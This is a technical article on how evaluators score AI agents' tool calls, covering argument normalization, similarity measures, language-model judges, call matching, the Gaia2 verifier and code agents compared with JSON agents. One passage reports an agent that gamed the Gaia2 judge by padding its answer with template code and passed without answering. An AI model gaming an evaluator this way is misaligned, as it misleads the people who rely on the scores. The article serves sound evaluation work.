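A date can be written correctly in many ways. *Switchcraft* found that the Berkeley checker rejected "15 June" when the reference had "15th June", and rejected `1990-05-15T00:00:00` when the reference had the same timestamp followed by `Z`, for Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The revised checker treats the two timestamps as equal. That is harmless for a date of birth, as in the example, but a timestamp without a time zone usually means local time, so for a meeting in New York the two could be four or five hours apart.

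When an argument is a date or time, it is safer to convert both the recorded and reference values to a date, or to an exact time if the zone is known, and then compare them strictly. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model judge whether arguments have the same meaning but tells it to be strict about time periods, so a range of several days doesn't match a single date. The request must also contain enough information to determine the date. *Switchcraft* had to edit 85 of the 506 ConFETTI requests because the reference contained a year (or month and year) that nothing in the conversation specified. One reference also had the wrong time. The user asked for 4:20 p.m. Eastern, which was 20:20 UTC, but the reference had 09:20.

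For lists, the evaluator has to decide whether order matters. The Berkeley checker compares lists in order, so it rejects a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" if the reference lists those keywords in the opposite order. *Switchcraft* compares simple lists as multisets, which ignore order but count repetitions. If an agent passed A17 twice to a batch refund tool, a comparison of plain sets would miss the second refund. But ignoring order everywhere would accept some wrong calls, such as one that swaps latitude and longitude. A tool's schema seldom specifies whether a list's order matters, so the reference should include this information.

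List arguments cause another problem in the Berkeley format because it also puts the accepted values in a list. A reference of `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` could mean that either `[1, 2]` or `[3, 4]` is acceptable, or that the argument is a list containing both. According to *Switchcraft*, the Berkeley checker always applies the first reading. The revised checker uses the tool's definition to determine which reading applies. It also compares nested objects field by field, applying the appropriate rule to each value.

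Omitting an optional parameter and stating its default should both pass, as with the refund's currency. *Switchcraft* describes a search that omitted `page` when the reference had `page=0`. The Berkeley checker reported a missing parameter, although the tool's description gave 0 as the default. An omission should still fail if the user asked for something other than the default, such as a refund in euros.

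### A normalization that goes wrong

Before comparing strings, many scorers normalize them, which means removing differences that shouldn't count. A common method converts everything to lowercase and removes spaces and punctuation:

```python
def normalize(text):
    return "".join(c for c in text.lower() if c.isalnum())

normalize("Miami, FL") == normalize("miami fl")    # True, as intended
normalize("1.5") == normalize("15")                # True, but wrong
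normalize("25.50") == normalize("2550")            # True, but wrong
normalize("-40") == normalize("40")                # True, but wrong
```

With this function, an agent that refunded $2,550 for order A22 instead of $25.50 would pass if the amounts reached the scorer as strings. The type check would normally catch strings in a numeric field, but some evaluators convert all arguments to strings first to make comparison easier.

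The remedy is to compare numbers by value rather than strip all their punctuation. The scorer that Hugging Face hosts for GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, removes only dollar signs, percent signs and commas, then converts the rest to a number. "1.5" and "15" stay different, and "$1,000" equals 1000. But the scorer would convert "1,5", which means one and a half in much of Europe, to 15. It would also convert "60%" to 60, although the correct value in the die-rolling question is 0.6.

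The scorer should choose the comparison rule based on the parameter's meaning in the tool definition rather than how the value looks. If it converted every string that looks like a number, it would treat software versions 1.1 and 1.10 as equal, although they are different releases. A few pairs that must match and a few that must not, such as "1.5" and "15", provide a quick test of any new rule.

### Similarity scores and language-model judges

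Normalization helps little with free text. Suppose the shop adds a tool, `send_message(customer_id, text)`, and the reference text is "Refund sent for order A17". An agent could write many acceptable messages that share few words with the reference.

One option is to measure how similar the texts are. ROUGE-L, a measure originally developed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If the texts have *m* and *n* words and the sequence has *l*, the score is 2*l* / (*m* + *n*). Here are two messages compared with the reference:

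| Agent's message | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refund sent for order A22 | 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) | 0.80 |
| We have returned your money for A17 | 2 × 2 / (7 + 5) | 0.33 |

The message about the wrong order scores much higher than the correct one, so any threshold that passes the correct message also passes the wrong one. *ToolLIFT* uses ROUGE-L only as a reward during training, where partial credit helps a model improve, and not to decide whether a finished plan is correct. *Switchcraft* tried BLEU, another measure of shared wording, and rejected it because wrong calls could score high and correct calls could score low.

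Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, so comparing them handles different wording better. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest semantic comparison for cases like "Miami, FL", though they didn't test it. *Switchcraft* uses embeddings when normalized strings still differ and the reference has more than one word, and accepts a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. But two messages that differ only in an order number can have very similar embeddings. An evaluator who uses a threshold should test it on pairs with a changed name, a changed number or an added "not".

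A language model can judge the text instead. In Xu and colleagues' test, the function names must match exactly, and GPT-5.2 then decides whether the arguments mean the same as those in the reference. The judge sees the user's request but may use it only to interpret the reference, not to add requirements. Without this restriction, the judge could pass a call that looked sensible but differed from the reference.

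Some evaluators use a language model to judge the whole comparison. *UniACE* (2026) puts the Berkeley rules, including the strict match on function names, into a prompt and asks the model to return a score of 0 or 1. This has little advantage for rules that a short program can apply. Kutschka and Geiger chose the Berkeley tests partly to avoid the cost and variability of a judge. *Switchcraft* also tried a judge as its main scorer and found that it often passed calls whose values were slightly wrong. How often judges agree with people has to be tested separately, but it makes sense to give them as few decisions as possible.

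### Sending only mismatched values to a judge

*ToolLIFT* scores plans in two stages. First, a program passes a plan if each reference call has a counterpart with the same function name and its required arguments match exactly or numerically. It fails a plan if a required tool is missing or if an argument comes from the wrong kind of source, for example if the agent made up a value that an earlier call should have supplied. A language model then judges the remaining plans, most of which have the right tools but different values. The final accuracy is the share of plans that either the program or the model accepted.

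The judge's instructions depend on the type of value. Names, identifiers, file paths, dates and numbers must keep the same meaning as in the reference, whereas free text can use different words if it includes all the key information. The judge ignores extra arguments and calls. Ignoring them may be reasonable for the planning tasks in the paper, but on the refund task the judge would pass an agent that also refunded an undamaged order.

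This arrangement takes less computation than judging every call. The judge can turn a failure into a pass, but it can't fail a plan that the program has accepted. It can therefore correct a false negative by recognizing "Miami, FL" as a match, or create a false positive by overlooking a wrong digit. A refund of 400 dollars instead of 40 is a mismatched value, so it goes to the judge, even though a program could have rejected it with certainty.

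An evaluator can close this gap by marking in the reference which parameters a judge may consider:

```python
{"name": "refund",
 "match": {"order_id": "exact", "amount": "number", "currency": "exact"}}

{"name": "send_message",
 "match": {"customer_id": "exact", "text": "judge"}}
```

A call with a wrong amount or customer number now fails without reaching the judge, which receives only the message text. The program can also check that the text contains "A17" before the judge evaluates the rest. If the scorer saves both the program's result and the judge's verdict, people can later review the calls that passed only because of the judge.

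## Matching a whole sequence of calls

A log and its reference usually contain several calls each. A scoring method must specify which logged call to compare with which reference call, whether order matters, and how to score unmatched calls.

### One log under seven measures

Let the reference be *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ and the log *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. Two calls match if they pass whatever single-call rules the evaluator has chosen. The common measures are:

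- Exact sequence match: the log and the reference have the same length, and each *p*ᵢ matches *r*ᵢ.
- In-order match: the log contains a match for every reference call, in the reference's order. Other calls may come before, between or after them.
- Any-order match: every reference call has its own match somewhere in the log. Other calls may be present.
- Correct prefix length: the largest *k* for which the first *k* calls of the log match the first *k* calls of the reference.
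- Precision, |*M*| / *n*, and recall, |*M*| / *m*, where *M* is a set of matching pairs that uses each call at most once.
- F1, which here simplifies to 2|*M*| / (*n* + *m*).

Suppose an agent does the refund task like this:

```
1. list_orders("C7")
2. get_order("A22")
3. refund("A22", 25.50)
4. refund("A17", 40)
```

The reference has three calls: `list_orders`, the refund of A17 and the refund of A22, in that order. The scores are:

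| Measure | Score | Reason | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | Fail | Extra lookup, refunds swapped | Regression tests, where any change deserves a look |
| In order | Fail | A22 comes before A17 | Workflows with a prescribed order |
| Any order | Pass | All three calls are present | Gathering information |
| Correct prefix length | 1 | The second call differs | Finding where a plan first goes wrong |
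| Precision | 0.75 | One call of four has no match | Counting unnecessary calls |
| Recall | 1.00 | Nothing is missing | Finding omitted steps |
| F1 | 0.86 | 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) | Comparing versions of an agent |

The customer got the right refund, so both failures are false negatives. But none of these measures distinguishes a harmless extra call from a harmful one. If the agent had refunded an undamaged order in step 2 instead of looking up A22, none of the seven scores would change.

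Toolkits for building and testing agents include several of these measures. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines precision, recall and the three pass-or-fail matches. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses the exact match by default, and its *Evaluation Criteria* page recommends that match for enforcing a specific path. The page recommends the any-order match when order makes no difference, such as when an agent issues five search queries.

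Similar names can stand for different rules. LangChain describes the `unordered` mode in its AgentEvals library as allowing the same tool calls in any order. Taken literally, this rule doesn't allow the extra lookup, so it would fail a log that ADK's `ANY_ORDER` passes. LangChain suggests its strict mode for checking that an agent looks up a policy before authorizing something. An in-order match tests the same requirement without failing an agent that also looks up something else.

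Prefix length suits agents that write a whole plan before running any of it, because a mistake early in the plan can deprive later tools of their input. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, trained small models to plan this way and measured how many tools each plan got right before its first error. They compared tool names only. They also reported what share of the steps from one tool to the next followed a permitted connection in a graph of the tools. On one dataset, with Mistral-7B as the underlying model, GRAFT and an older method called GNN4Plan both scored 1.00 for permitted steps, but their other scores were far apart:

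| Method | Exact sequence | Average correct prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4Plan | 12.2% | 1.06 tools |
| GRAFT | 63.2% | 2.63 tools |

GNN4Plan chooses each tool from the permitted successors of the last one, so it cannot take a forbidden step, but it can still choose the wrong tool. Scoring against a reference that contains only dependencies has the same limitation, because it can show whether the agent made its calls in a permitted order but not whether the task needed those calls.

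### Pairing calls one to one

Any-order match, precision, recall and F1 depend on the set of pairs *M*. The simplest way to build *M* is a greedy algorithm that goes through the logged calls in order and pairs each with the first unused reference call it matches. This can miss matches when one logged call fits several reference calls.

Suppose the reference contains two searches, `search(Paris)` and `search(Paris, 3 May)`. The scorer uses subset matching, so extra arguments are allowed. The agent makes both searches, the dated one first:

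| Agent's call | Fits `search(Paris)`? | Fits `search(Paris, 3 May)`? |
|---|---|---|
| `search(Paris, 3 May)` | Yes | Yes |
| `search(Paris)` | Yes | No, the date is missing |

Greedy pairing matches the dated call with the undated reference, because that reference comes first in the list. This leaves only the dated reference for the undated call, and the two don't match. The scorer therefore finds one match, and precision and recall are both 0.5, although the agent made exactly the calls in the reference. The best pairing matches each call with its identical reference, which gives two matches. Greedy pairing would also have found both if the agent had made the undated call first.

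The remedy is a maximum bipartite matching. A bipartite graph has two groups of points, here the logged calls and the reference calls, with lines only between the groups. A line connects two calls that match, and a maximum matching selects as many lines as possible without using any call twice. A short program can find one by letting a new call displace an earlier one, provided the earlier call can move to another reference:

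```python
def pair(log, reference, matches):
    partner = {}                  # reference index -> log index

    def place(i, tried):
        for j, ref in enumerate(reference):
            if j in tried or not matches(log[i], ref):
                continue
            tried.add(j)
            if j not in partner or place(partner[j], tried):
                partner[j] = i
                return True
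        return False

    for i in range(len(log)):
        place(i, set())
    return partner
```

In the Paris example, the program first matches the dated call with the undated reference. When it reaches the undated call, it checks whether the dated call can match another reference, moves the dated call to the dated reference, and matches the undated call with the undated reference.

Greedy pairing is safe when only identical calls match, because it doesn't matter which of several identical calls the scorer uses. It can pair calls badly under looser rules, such as subset matching, overlapping lists of accepted values, numerical tolerances and language-model judges. In-order matching is safe even under these rules, because taking the earliest possible match for each reference call in turn leaves the most recorded calls for the rest.

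Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) reviewed the scoring code of eight evaluation tools in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. They found that the Berkeley leaderboard, LangChain's AgentEvals and the DeepEval library pair calls greedily, while the RAGAS library sorts the calls and compares them as sets. Their own library, AuditKIT, uses maximum matching.

### Parallel calls and alternative routes in AuditKIT

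AuditKIT writes a reference as a list of turns, each containing the calls that belong in one response from the model. Calls in the same turn are independent, and later turns depend on earlier ones. The refund reference has two turns:

```
[[list_orders("C7")],
 [refund("A17", 40), refund("A22", 25.50)]]
```

Precision, recall and F1 ignore the turns and compare all the calls together. Three further scores measure whether the agent grouped its calls as the reference does:

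- Parallel recall is the share of reference turns with two or more calls whose calls the agent made together in one response.
- Parallel precision considers the agent's responses that contain two or more matched calls. It is the share in which those calls all come from the same reference turn.
- Detection is 1 if the run and the reference agree on whether any response should contain several calls, and 0 otherwise.

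An agent could make the three reference calls in several ways:

| Agent's responses | F1 | Parallel recall | Parallel precision | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the orders, then issue both refunds together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List the orders, refund A17, refund A22, each in its own response | 1 | 0 | No score | 0 |
| All three calls in one response | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that issues the refunds one at a time takes a little longer, but the customer still gets the right amount. Requesting everything at once is more worrying because the agent wrote the refund calls before it could read the list of orders, so it must have guessed the order numbers and amounts or taken them from somewhere else. F1 alone can't distinguish these runs.

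The parallel precision score is missing from the table because no response in that run contained two matched calls, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero. AuditKIT omits the score in this case instead of reporting 0. It also leaves a run unscored if the recorder marked its tool calls as unavailable.

Arora and colleagues warn that the turn scores measure agreement with the reference's structure, not success at the task. An agent can make independent calls one after another and still complete the task, and a log of calls doesn't show whether the agent used the results.

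A reference in AuditKIT can also list several permitted routes. For a question about whether Paris or Rome is warmer, one route might call `get_weather` for each city and another might call `compare_weather` once for both. The library compares the run with every route and chooses the one with the highest F1, breaking ties by recall and then by other measures. All the reported scores come from that one route. Arora and colleagues call the result optimistic because the library chooses the route after seeing the run.

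Choosing by F1 can still give odd results. Suppose the refund reference permits the three-call route and a longer one that also looks up all five orders, for eight calls in total. An agent lists the orders, looks up only the two damaged ones and issues both refunds:

| Route | Matched calls | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Eight calls | 5 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

AuditKIT would score the run against the longer route and report a recall of 0.63, as if the agent had left out three steps, even though the run contains every call on the shorter route. An evaluator who wants a pass-or-fail verdict can avoid this by testing the run against each route separately and passing it if it satisfies any of them.

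### Pairing by text similarity in M³-Bench

The methods described so far need a yes-or-no answer for each pair of calls. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a degree of similarity instead. The benchmark tests agents on tasks that start from an image, such as estimating the prices of the products on a shelf. Its 211 reference runs contain 1,337 calls.

The scorer writes each call's tool name and arguments as a line of text and embeds it. It compares only calls to the same tool, using cosine similarity, so a search cannot match a refund. Within each tool, it uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a pair with similarity *S* is 1 − *S*, or a fixed value if *S* is below a threshold. The scorer then discards pairs below the threshold.

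Maximum bipartite matching maximizes only the number of pairs, whereas this method also takes into account how similar the paired calls are. If two logged refunds each resemble both reference refunds, it pairs each with its most similar counterpart where possible. It also gives credit for calls with slightly different wording, and the same calls always produce the same pairs, which is harder to guarantee with a language-model judge. But it shares the usual weakness of embeddings, so a refund of 400 dollars could easily clear the threshold for matching a refund of 40.

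After pairing the calls, Zhou and colleagues compute precision and recall, then score the structure of the run. Their measures resemble AuditKIT's turn scores but give partial credit:

- Step coherence falls when the agent spreads the calls of one reference step over several steps. If it uses *k* steps, that reference step scores 1/*k*.
- Merge purity falls when the agent combines calls from different reference steps. It is 1 − *H*(*G*|*P*) / log *g*, where *g* is the number of reference steps with a match. The entropy *H*(*G*|*P*) is the remaining uncertainty about a matched call's reference step once its step in the agent's run is known.
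- Order consistency takes matched calls two at a time, leaving out those that share a step in either sequence, and gives the share in the same order in both.

If the refund agent issues its two refunds in separate responses, the refund step scores 1/2 and the listing step scores 1. The average of these scores, weighted by each step's number of matched calls, gives a step coherence of 0.67. If the agent makes all three calls in one response, merge purity is only 0.08.

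An agent that matched only one easy call would get perfect structure scores, because it would have no other matched call to misplace. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply each run's structure scores by its recall, so a low published score for order may come from missing calls rather than misordered ones.

Their results for models from 2025 show why precision needs care:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Task completion, as judged by language models |
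|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 averaged 14.8 calls per task, while the references averaged 6.3, so its precision couldn't have exceeded about 0.43 even if it had matched every reference call. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged only 2.7 calls per task. A larger share of them matched, so someone choosing a model by precision alone would have picked it, even though it left most of the work undone and completed less than GPT-5.

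### The Gaia2 verifier, step by step

Meta's verifier for Gaia2 gives only a pass or a fail. It ignores read calls and compares the agent's writes with a dependency graph.

To use all of its checks, the refund task needs a message and a time. Suppose the shop tells the agent to refund the damaged orders and then, exactly three minutes after the refunds, confirm them to the customer with `send_message`. The reference graph is:

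```
refund("A17", 40) ────┐
                      ├── 180 seconds ──> send_message("C7", "We have refunded A17 and A22.")
refund("A22", 25.50) ─┘
```

Both refunds are parents of the message, which means they must come before it. As *ARE* describes it, the verifier works as follows:

1. It counts the agent's calls to each write tool. The counts must equal those in the reference, here two refunds and one message. If they differ, the run fails immediately.
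2. It puts the reference calls in topological order, so that each call comes after its parents. The two refunds come first, in either order, followed by the message.
3. For each reference call, it looks for an agent call to the same tool that it has not already paired. Arguments such as the order number and amount must match exactly. For the message text, a language model compares the two versions, with the user's task as context and instructions specific to the tool. The instructions for emails, for example, cover the signature.
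4. It checks that the calls it has paired with the parents came earlier in the agent's log.
5. If the reference specifies a delay of more than one second, it measures the agent's delay from the call it paired with the parent. With Gaia2's tolerance, the message must come 175 to 205 seconds after the refunds.
6. The run passes if every reference call has a partner that meets these conditions.

Here are two runs, with times in minutes and seconds:

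| Run A | Run B |
|---|---|
| 0:08 `list_orders("C7")` | 0:08 `list_orders("C7")` |
| 0:20 `refund("A22", 25.50)` | 0:20 `refund("A17", 40)` |
| 0:22 `refund("A17", 40)` | 3:25 `send_message("C7", "A17 and A22 are refunded.")` |
| 3:31 `send_message("C7", "Your money for A17 and A22 is on its way.")` | 3:31 `refund("A22", 25.50)` |

Run A contains two refunds and one message, so it passes the count. The verifier pairs the reference refund of A17 with the call at 0:22 and the refund of A22 with the call at 0:20. Their reversed order doesn't matter because neither is a parent of the other. The customer number in the message matches exactly, and the judge should accept the text. Both refunds came before the message, by 189 and 191 seconds, so the run passes.

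Run B also passes the count, and the verifier finds a partner for each refund. The message has the right customer number and acceptable text, but its parents are the refunds of A17 and A22. The agent sent it 185 seconds after refunding A17 and six seconds before refunding A22, so the message has no valid partner and the run fails. Both runs end with the same refunds and one message to the customer, so a check of the final balances would pass both. But in run B, the agent told the customer about a refund it had not yet made.

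If the agent made as many calls as the reference contains, and each reference call is paired with a different agent call, the agent made no extra writes. Checking the count first also saves work, because a run with too many refunds fails before the verifier has to call the judge.

The method in step 3 is greedy, and *ARE* describes no step for undoing an earlier pairing. This makes little difference when arguments must match exactly. But if a task required two messages to the same customer, one saying that a refund had been issued and one naming the order, the judge might match the agent's detailed message to the general reference. The agent's general message could then fail to match the detailed reference, as in the Paris example.

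The judge can also be exploited. In search tasks, where the only write is the final answer, an agent passed by filling its message with increasingly complex template code. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no useful answer. This exploit led Meta to add its check on messages.

In a conversation with several turns, the verifier can run after each turn and start the next one only if the agent has passed so far. Otherwise, the scripted conversation could continue even though it no longer fits what the agent did. If the script has the customer reply to the agent's message, the platform needs that message's identifier, which doesn't exist until the agent sends it. The verifier can supply the identifier because it has paired the agent's message with the corresponding one in the reference. For Gaia2's hidden test set, whose reference calls are not available during the run, the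 next turn starts whenever the agent reports back to the user.

### Repeated calls, corrected errors and partial credit

The score for repeated calls depends on whether a call can be matched more than once. Google Cloud's definition of precision counts how many of the agent's calls "also appear" in the reference. Read literally, this gives a precision of 1.0 if the agent refunds A17 twice and the reference does so once. One-to-one pairing would leave the second refund unmatched and lower precision. Similarly, if the reference requires the agent to check an order before and after refunding it, a literal reading of recall would count a single check as both.

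Four runs show how the measures differ. Each begins with `list_orders`, and the last column applies the Gaia2 verifier's rules to the original reference, without the message:

| What the agent does next | Any order | F1, all calls | F1, writes only | Gaia2 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up three orders, then refunds A17 and A22 | Pass | 0.67 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Refunds A17 twice, then A22 | Pass | 0.86 | 0.80 | Fail |
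| Refunds an undamaged order, reverses it, then refunds A17 and A22 | Pass | 0.75 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Refunds A17 and stops | Fail | 0.80 | 0.67 | Fail |

Only the first run is free of mistakes, yet it has the lowest F1 over all calls. Computing F1 over writes alone corrects this, but the run that refunds a customer twice still scores higher than the run that makes a mistake and reverses it. The any-order match passes the double refund because it allows extra writes as well as extra reads.

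Repeated reads rarely cause harm, but they can be a sign that an agent is stuck. AuditKIT therefore has a separate measure that counts exact repeats of earlier calls and needs no reference. This measure can flag sensible repeats too, such as checking an order again after refunding it.

In the third run in the table, the agent makes an error and then corrects it. The run fails under the Gaia2 rules because it has three refunds instead of two, and because it calls a tool that the reference never uses. Zhou and colleagues' method pairs calls regardless of the step in which they occur, so a correct call can match even if the agent first got it wrong, and the earlier mistake only lowers precision. This leniency makes sense when the agent repeats a failed image search with better arguments, but not for payments if a reversed payment still counts as a violation.

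Partial credit is useful for finding out what an agent does well and for measuring small improvements, but an average can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Arora and colleagues tested two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on 100 Berkeley questions that each required several calls to different functions:

| Model | F1 over calls | Questions with every call correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 | 80% |
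| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.897 | 81% |

The smaller model is slightly ahead on one measure and the larger one on the other, but the differences are too small to show which is better. One question in five contained at least one error, although an F1 of about 0.9 could suggest that roughly one in ten did.

Partial credit for making the right calls in the wrong order has a similar problem. The *Trajectory Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a library for building agents, gives a language-model judge three small programs that test for exact, in-order and any-order matches. The judge then applies the developer's scoring guide. In the documentation's example, an agent should search a database and then format the results. It gets half credit if it uses the right tools in the wrong order. Half credit would be hard to justify for an agent that refunded a purchase before checking whether it was eligible for a refund.

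Averaging can also hide a failure when each exchange is scored pass or fail. ADK gives each exchange in a conversation a score of 1 or 0, averages the scores, and compares the result with a threshold set by the developer. If a customer makes five requests and the agent mishandles one, the average is 0.8. The conversation then passes at a threshold of 0.8, even if the mishandled request was for a refund. ADK recommends a threshold of 1.0 for developers who expect every exchange to match.

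## Applying the same criteria to code agents and JSON agents

Once a wrapper logs the function calls of code agents and JSON agents in one format, a single scorer can process both logs. The same rule can still give very different scores to a JSON agent and a code agent that are both correct.

### Two correct runs with different F1 scores

Let the refund reference contain the call to `list_orders` and the two refunds. The JSON agent made exactly these three calls. The code agent made eight, because its program also looked up all five orders:

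| | JSON agent | Code agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/3 | 3/8 |
| Recall | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| F1, write calls only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both agents refunded the right orders in full. The code agent's F1 also depends on how many orders the customer has. With *n* orders, the program makes *n* + 3 calls and its F1 is 6 / (*n* + 6). With 20 orders, the F1 falls to 0.23, although the program is the same and still correct.

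The bias reverses if someone copies the reference from the code agent's run. The reference then has eight calls, and the JSON agent makes three of them, so its recall is 3/8 and its F1 is 0.55.

Code agents may often make more calls than JSON agents. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, had a model solve thousands of invented tasks in simulated apps to produce training data. It made about 14.7 calls per task when it wrote Python and 4.5 when it wrote JSON. The Python and JSON tasks were different, so the call format may explain only part of the gap.

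Counting only write calls removes the bias on the refund task. The reference can still name reads that a policy requires, such as an eligibility check. The evaluator should still report the number of reads, because they can cost money or time. Anthropic, for instance, counts every call from a program toward the developer's rate limits. The read count belongs in a separate efficiency column, where it can't lower the score of a correct refund.

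Scores for how an agent groups its calls have a similar problem. AuditKIT's parallel precision is 0 for a JSON agent that requests the list and both refunds in one response. A code agent can put all three calls in one program and still read the list before issuing either refund, but it also scores 0 if the recorder treats the program as one response. Anthropic's interface returns the calls in separate responses as the program pauses for each result, so a recorder that groups by response would give a different score. These measures are best left out of a comparison between code agents and JSON agents.

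### Defaults and computed values

Suppose the code agent calls `refund("A17", 40)` through a stub that fills in the currency before passing the call on, while the JSON agent's application passes on only what the model wrote. The log then contains:

```
JSON agent:  refund(order_id="A17", amount=40)
Code agent:  refund(order_id="A17", amount=40, currency="USD")
```

Neither agent chose a currency, but a strict comparison passes only one, depending on whether the reference includes "USD". A stub that fills in `None`, like the one from Patel and colleagues, could cause another mismatch if the tool's real default were something else. Comparing the arguments as each agent wrote them treats both agents alike.

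Calculated numbers can also differ. In Patel and colleagues' circle-and-square task, the radius is 7, and a program that passes `2 * math.pi * 7` as the side of the square sends 43.982297 and further digits. A JSON agent has to write the number out and might stop at 43.98. With a relative tolerance *ε*, the scorer accepts a value *x* if

|*x* − *x*\*| ≤ *ε*|*x*\*|

where *x*\* is the reference value. If the reference is 43.98, the two values differ by 0.0023, or about 0.00005 of the reference:

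| Relative tolerance | Largest accepted difference | Program's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0044 | Accepted |
| 0.000001 | 0.000044 | Rejected |

If the reference instead has all the digits, the stricter tolerance rejects the JSON agent's rounded value. Python's function for comparing numbers, `math.isclose`, has a default relative tolerance of one billionth, so an evaluator who uses it and keeps the default will fail one of the two agents.

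Patel and colleagues say they compare strings after removing the punctuation. This method would not match "4398" with a much longer string of digits.

A relative tolerance of 0.0001 is fine for the side length of a square, but it would let an agent be wrong by up to a dollar on a 10,000-dollar refund, so amounts of money still need a fixed tolerance.

### Programs that fail as a whole

Suppose the code agent has already listed the orders and now writes a second program for the refunds, leaving out a quotation mark:

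```python
refund("A17", 40)
refund("A22, 25.50)
```

Python checks the whole program before running any of it, so neither refund happens. If a JSON agent makes the same slip in its second refund, the application can already have executed the first. The scores are:

| | Calls in the log | F1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON agent | `list_orders`, refund of A17 | 0.80 | Fail |
| Code agent | `list_orders` | 0.50 | Fail |

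Syntax errors affect code agents and JSON agents equally under a pass-or-fail rule, but with partial credit they lower a code agent's score more, because one error can stop the whole program from running. This difference grows with the number of calls. If each written call has a 1% chance of containing a syntax error, a program with 20 separate calls and a set of 20 JSON calls are each free of syntax errors about 82% of the time. However, on average 99% of the JSON calls can still run, compared with about 82% of the calls in the program. A loop narrows the gap because it contains only one written call, however many times it runs.

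If a program crashes partway through, the calls it has already made still take effect. If it refunds A17 before crashing, and the agent fixes it and reruns the whole program, A17 gets a second refund. Rerunning after a syntax error is harmless because the program hasn't made any calls yet. OpenAI advises developers to make functions idempotent where possible, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. The evaluator should therefore distinguish syntax errors from crashes and check which writes had already gone through.

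### Limits on turns, calls and time

The same limit on a run can be much stricter for one form of agent than for the other. If only two responses may contain calls, a JSON agent that issues its refunds one at a time will refund only A17, while the code agent can do the whole task in one response. If the limit is six calls, the code agent uses all six to list and look up the orders and never issues a refund, while the JSON agent finishes with three calls to spare.

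In the training data for *Simulate to Generalize*, each run had a limit of 50 steps. A JSON step could hold only one call, so a JSON run could make at most 50 calls, whereas a Python run could make more by putting a whole loop in one step.

| Reason for discarding a run | Python | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the step limit | 1 of 4,244 (0.02%) | 2,055 of 7,979 (25.8%) |
| The simulated tools failed | 1,201 of 4,244 (28.3%) | 723 of 7,979 (9.1%) |

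Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference in the first row to loops and branches, which a JSON agent has to carry out one call at a time. Some failures in the second row happened because an agent made so many calls in one step that the simulator timed out. A limit on steps therefore restricted the JSON runs, and a time limit on each step seems to have restricted the Python runs. The JSON rule was also stricter than necessary, since many interfaces let a model request several calls in one response.

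Counting turns can hide these differences. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, count each tool call and the reasoning after it as one turn for a conventional agent. For an agent that writes code, one turn is a whole program, with all its calls, and the reasoning after it. This is a reasonable way to count exchanges with the model, but it can't show which agent used the tools more. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex made about 2.5 tool calls per model step through a code tool, compared with about 1.0 through its usual tools. At those rates, a limit of 50 steps allows about 125 calls through the code tool and 50 through the usual tools.

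No single unit for limiting runs is neutral between code agents and JSON agents. An evaluator can limit model responses, tool calls, tokens and time together, set each limit high enough that few runs reach it, and report how many runs did. If a quarter of one agent's failures come from the step limit, the comparison needs repeating with a higher limit.

### Feedback during the run

A JSON agent receives the results of each response's calls before it decides what to do next, while a code agent usually sees no results until its program ends. Suppose the shop's payment service returns "busy, try again" for the first refund. The JSON agent reads the message and repeats the call. If a code agent's program doesn't handle this error, it crashes, and A22 gets no refund either. The agent could read the error and finish the job if it had another turn, but some tests allow only one program.

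Patel and colleagues tell the model to run code exactly once and then stop the loop before it can respond to the output. They say this gives code and JSON agents the same number of model calls per task. That may hold for simple requests, but by their account a JSON agent gets an extra turn for every link in a chained task. An extra turn lets an agent correct itself but also gives it another chance to make a mistake, so it is hard to know which form benefits. Rai allowed up to three program executions per task, which gives the agent a chance to fix errors.

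Some differences in feedback are part of how the agents work. If the record for A22 contains a note that the shop has already sent a replacement, a JSON agent sees the note before paying. A code agent's program reads only the fields named in its code, so if the note isn't one of them, it pays anyway. Felendler and colleagues explain that a code agent has to fix its loop limits and conditions in advance, and they found a few complex tasks in which a missed branch led to failure. An evaluator shouldn't correct for these differences, because they would affect customers too. By contrast, the evaluator chooses the number of repair attempts.

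An agent's score also depends on whether the interpreter keeps its state between programs. OpenAI's runtime starts each program afresh, so an agent that lists the orders in one program and refunds them in another may have to call `list_orders` again, and the repeated call lowers its precision to 3/4. Yang and colleagues kept their interpreter running between programs because otherwise the savings from combining calls would disappear.

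### What each agent knows about its tools

A code agent has to know what a tool returns before calling it. In the refund loop, the code agent writes `o["price"]`, and the program crashes if the field is called `total`. A JSON agent that sees `"total": 40` in the result can copy the number into its refund call. Documentation that omits return values therefore mostly disadvantages code agents.

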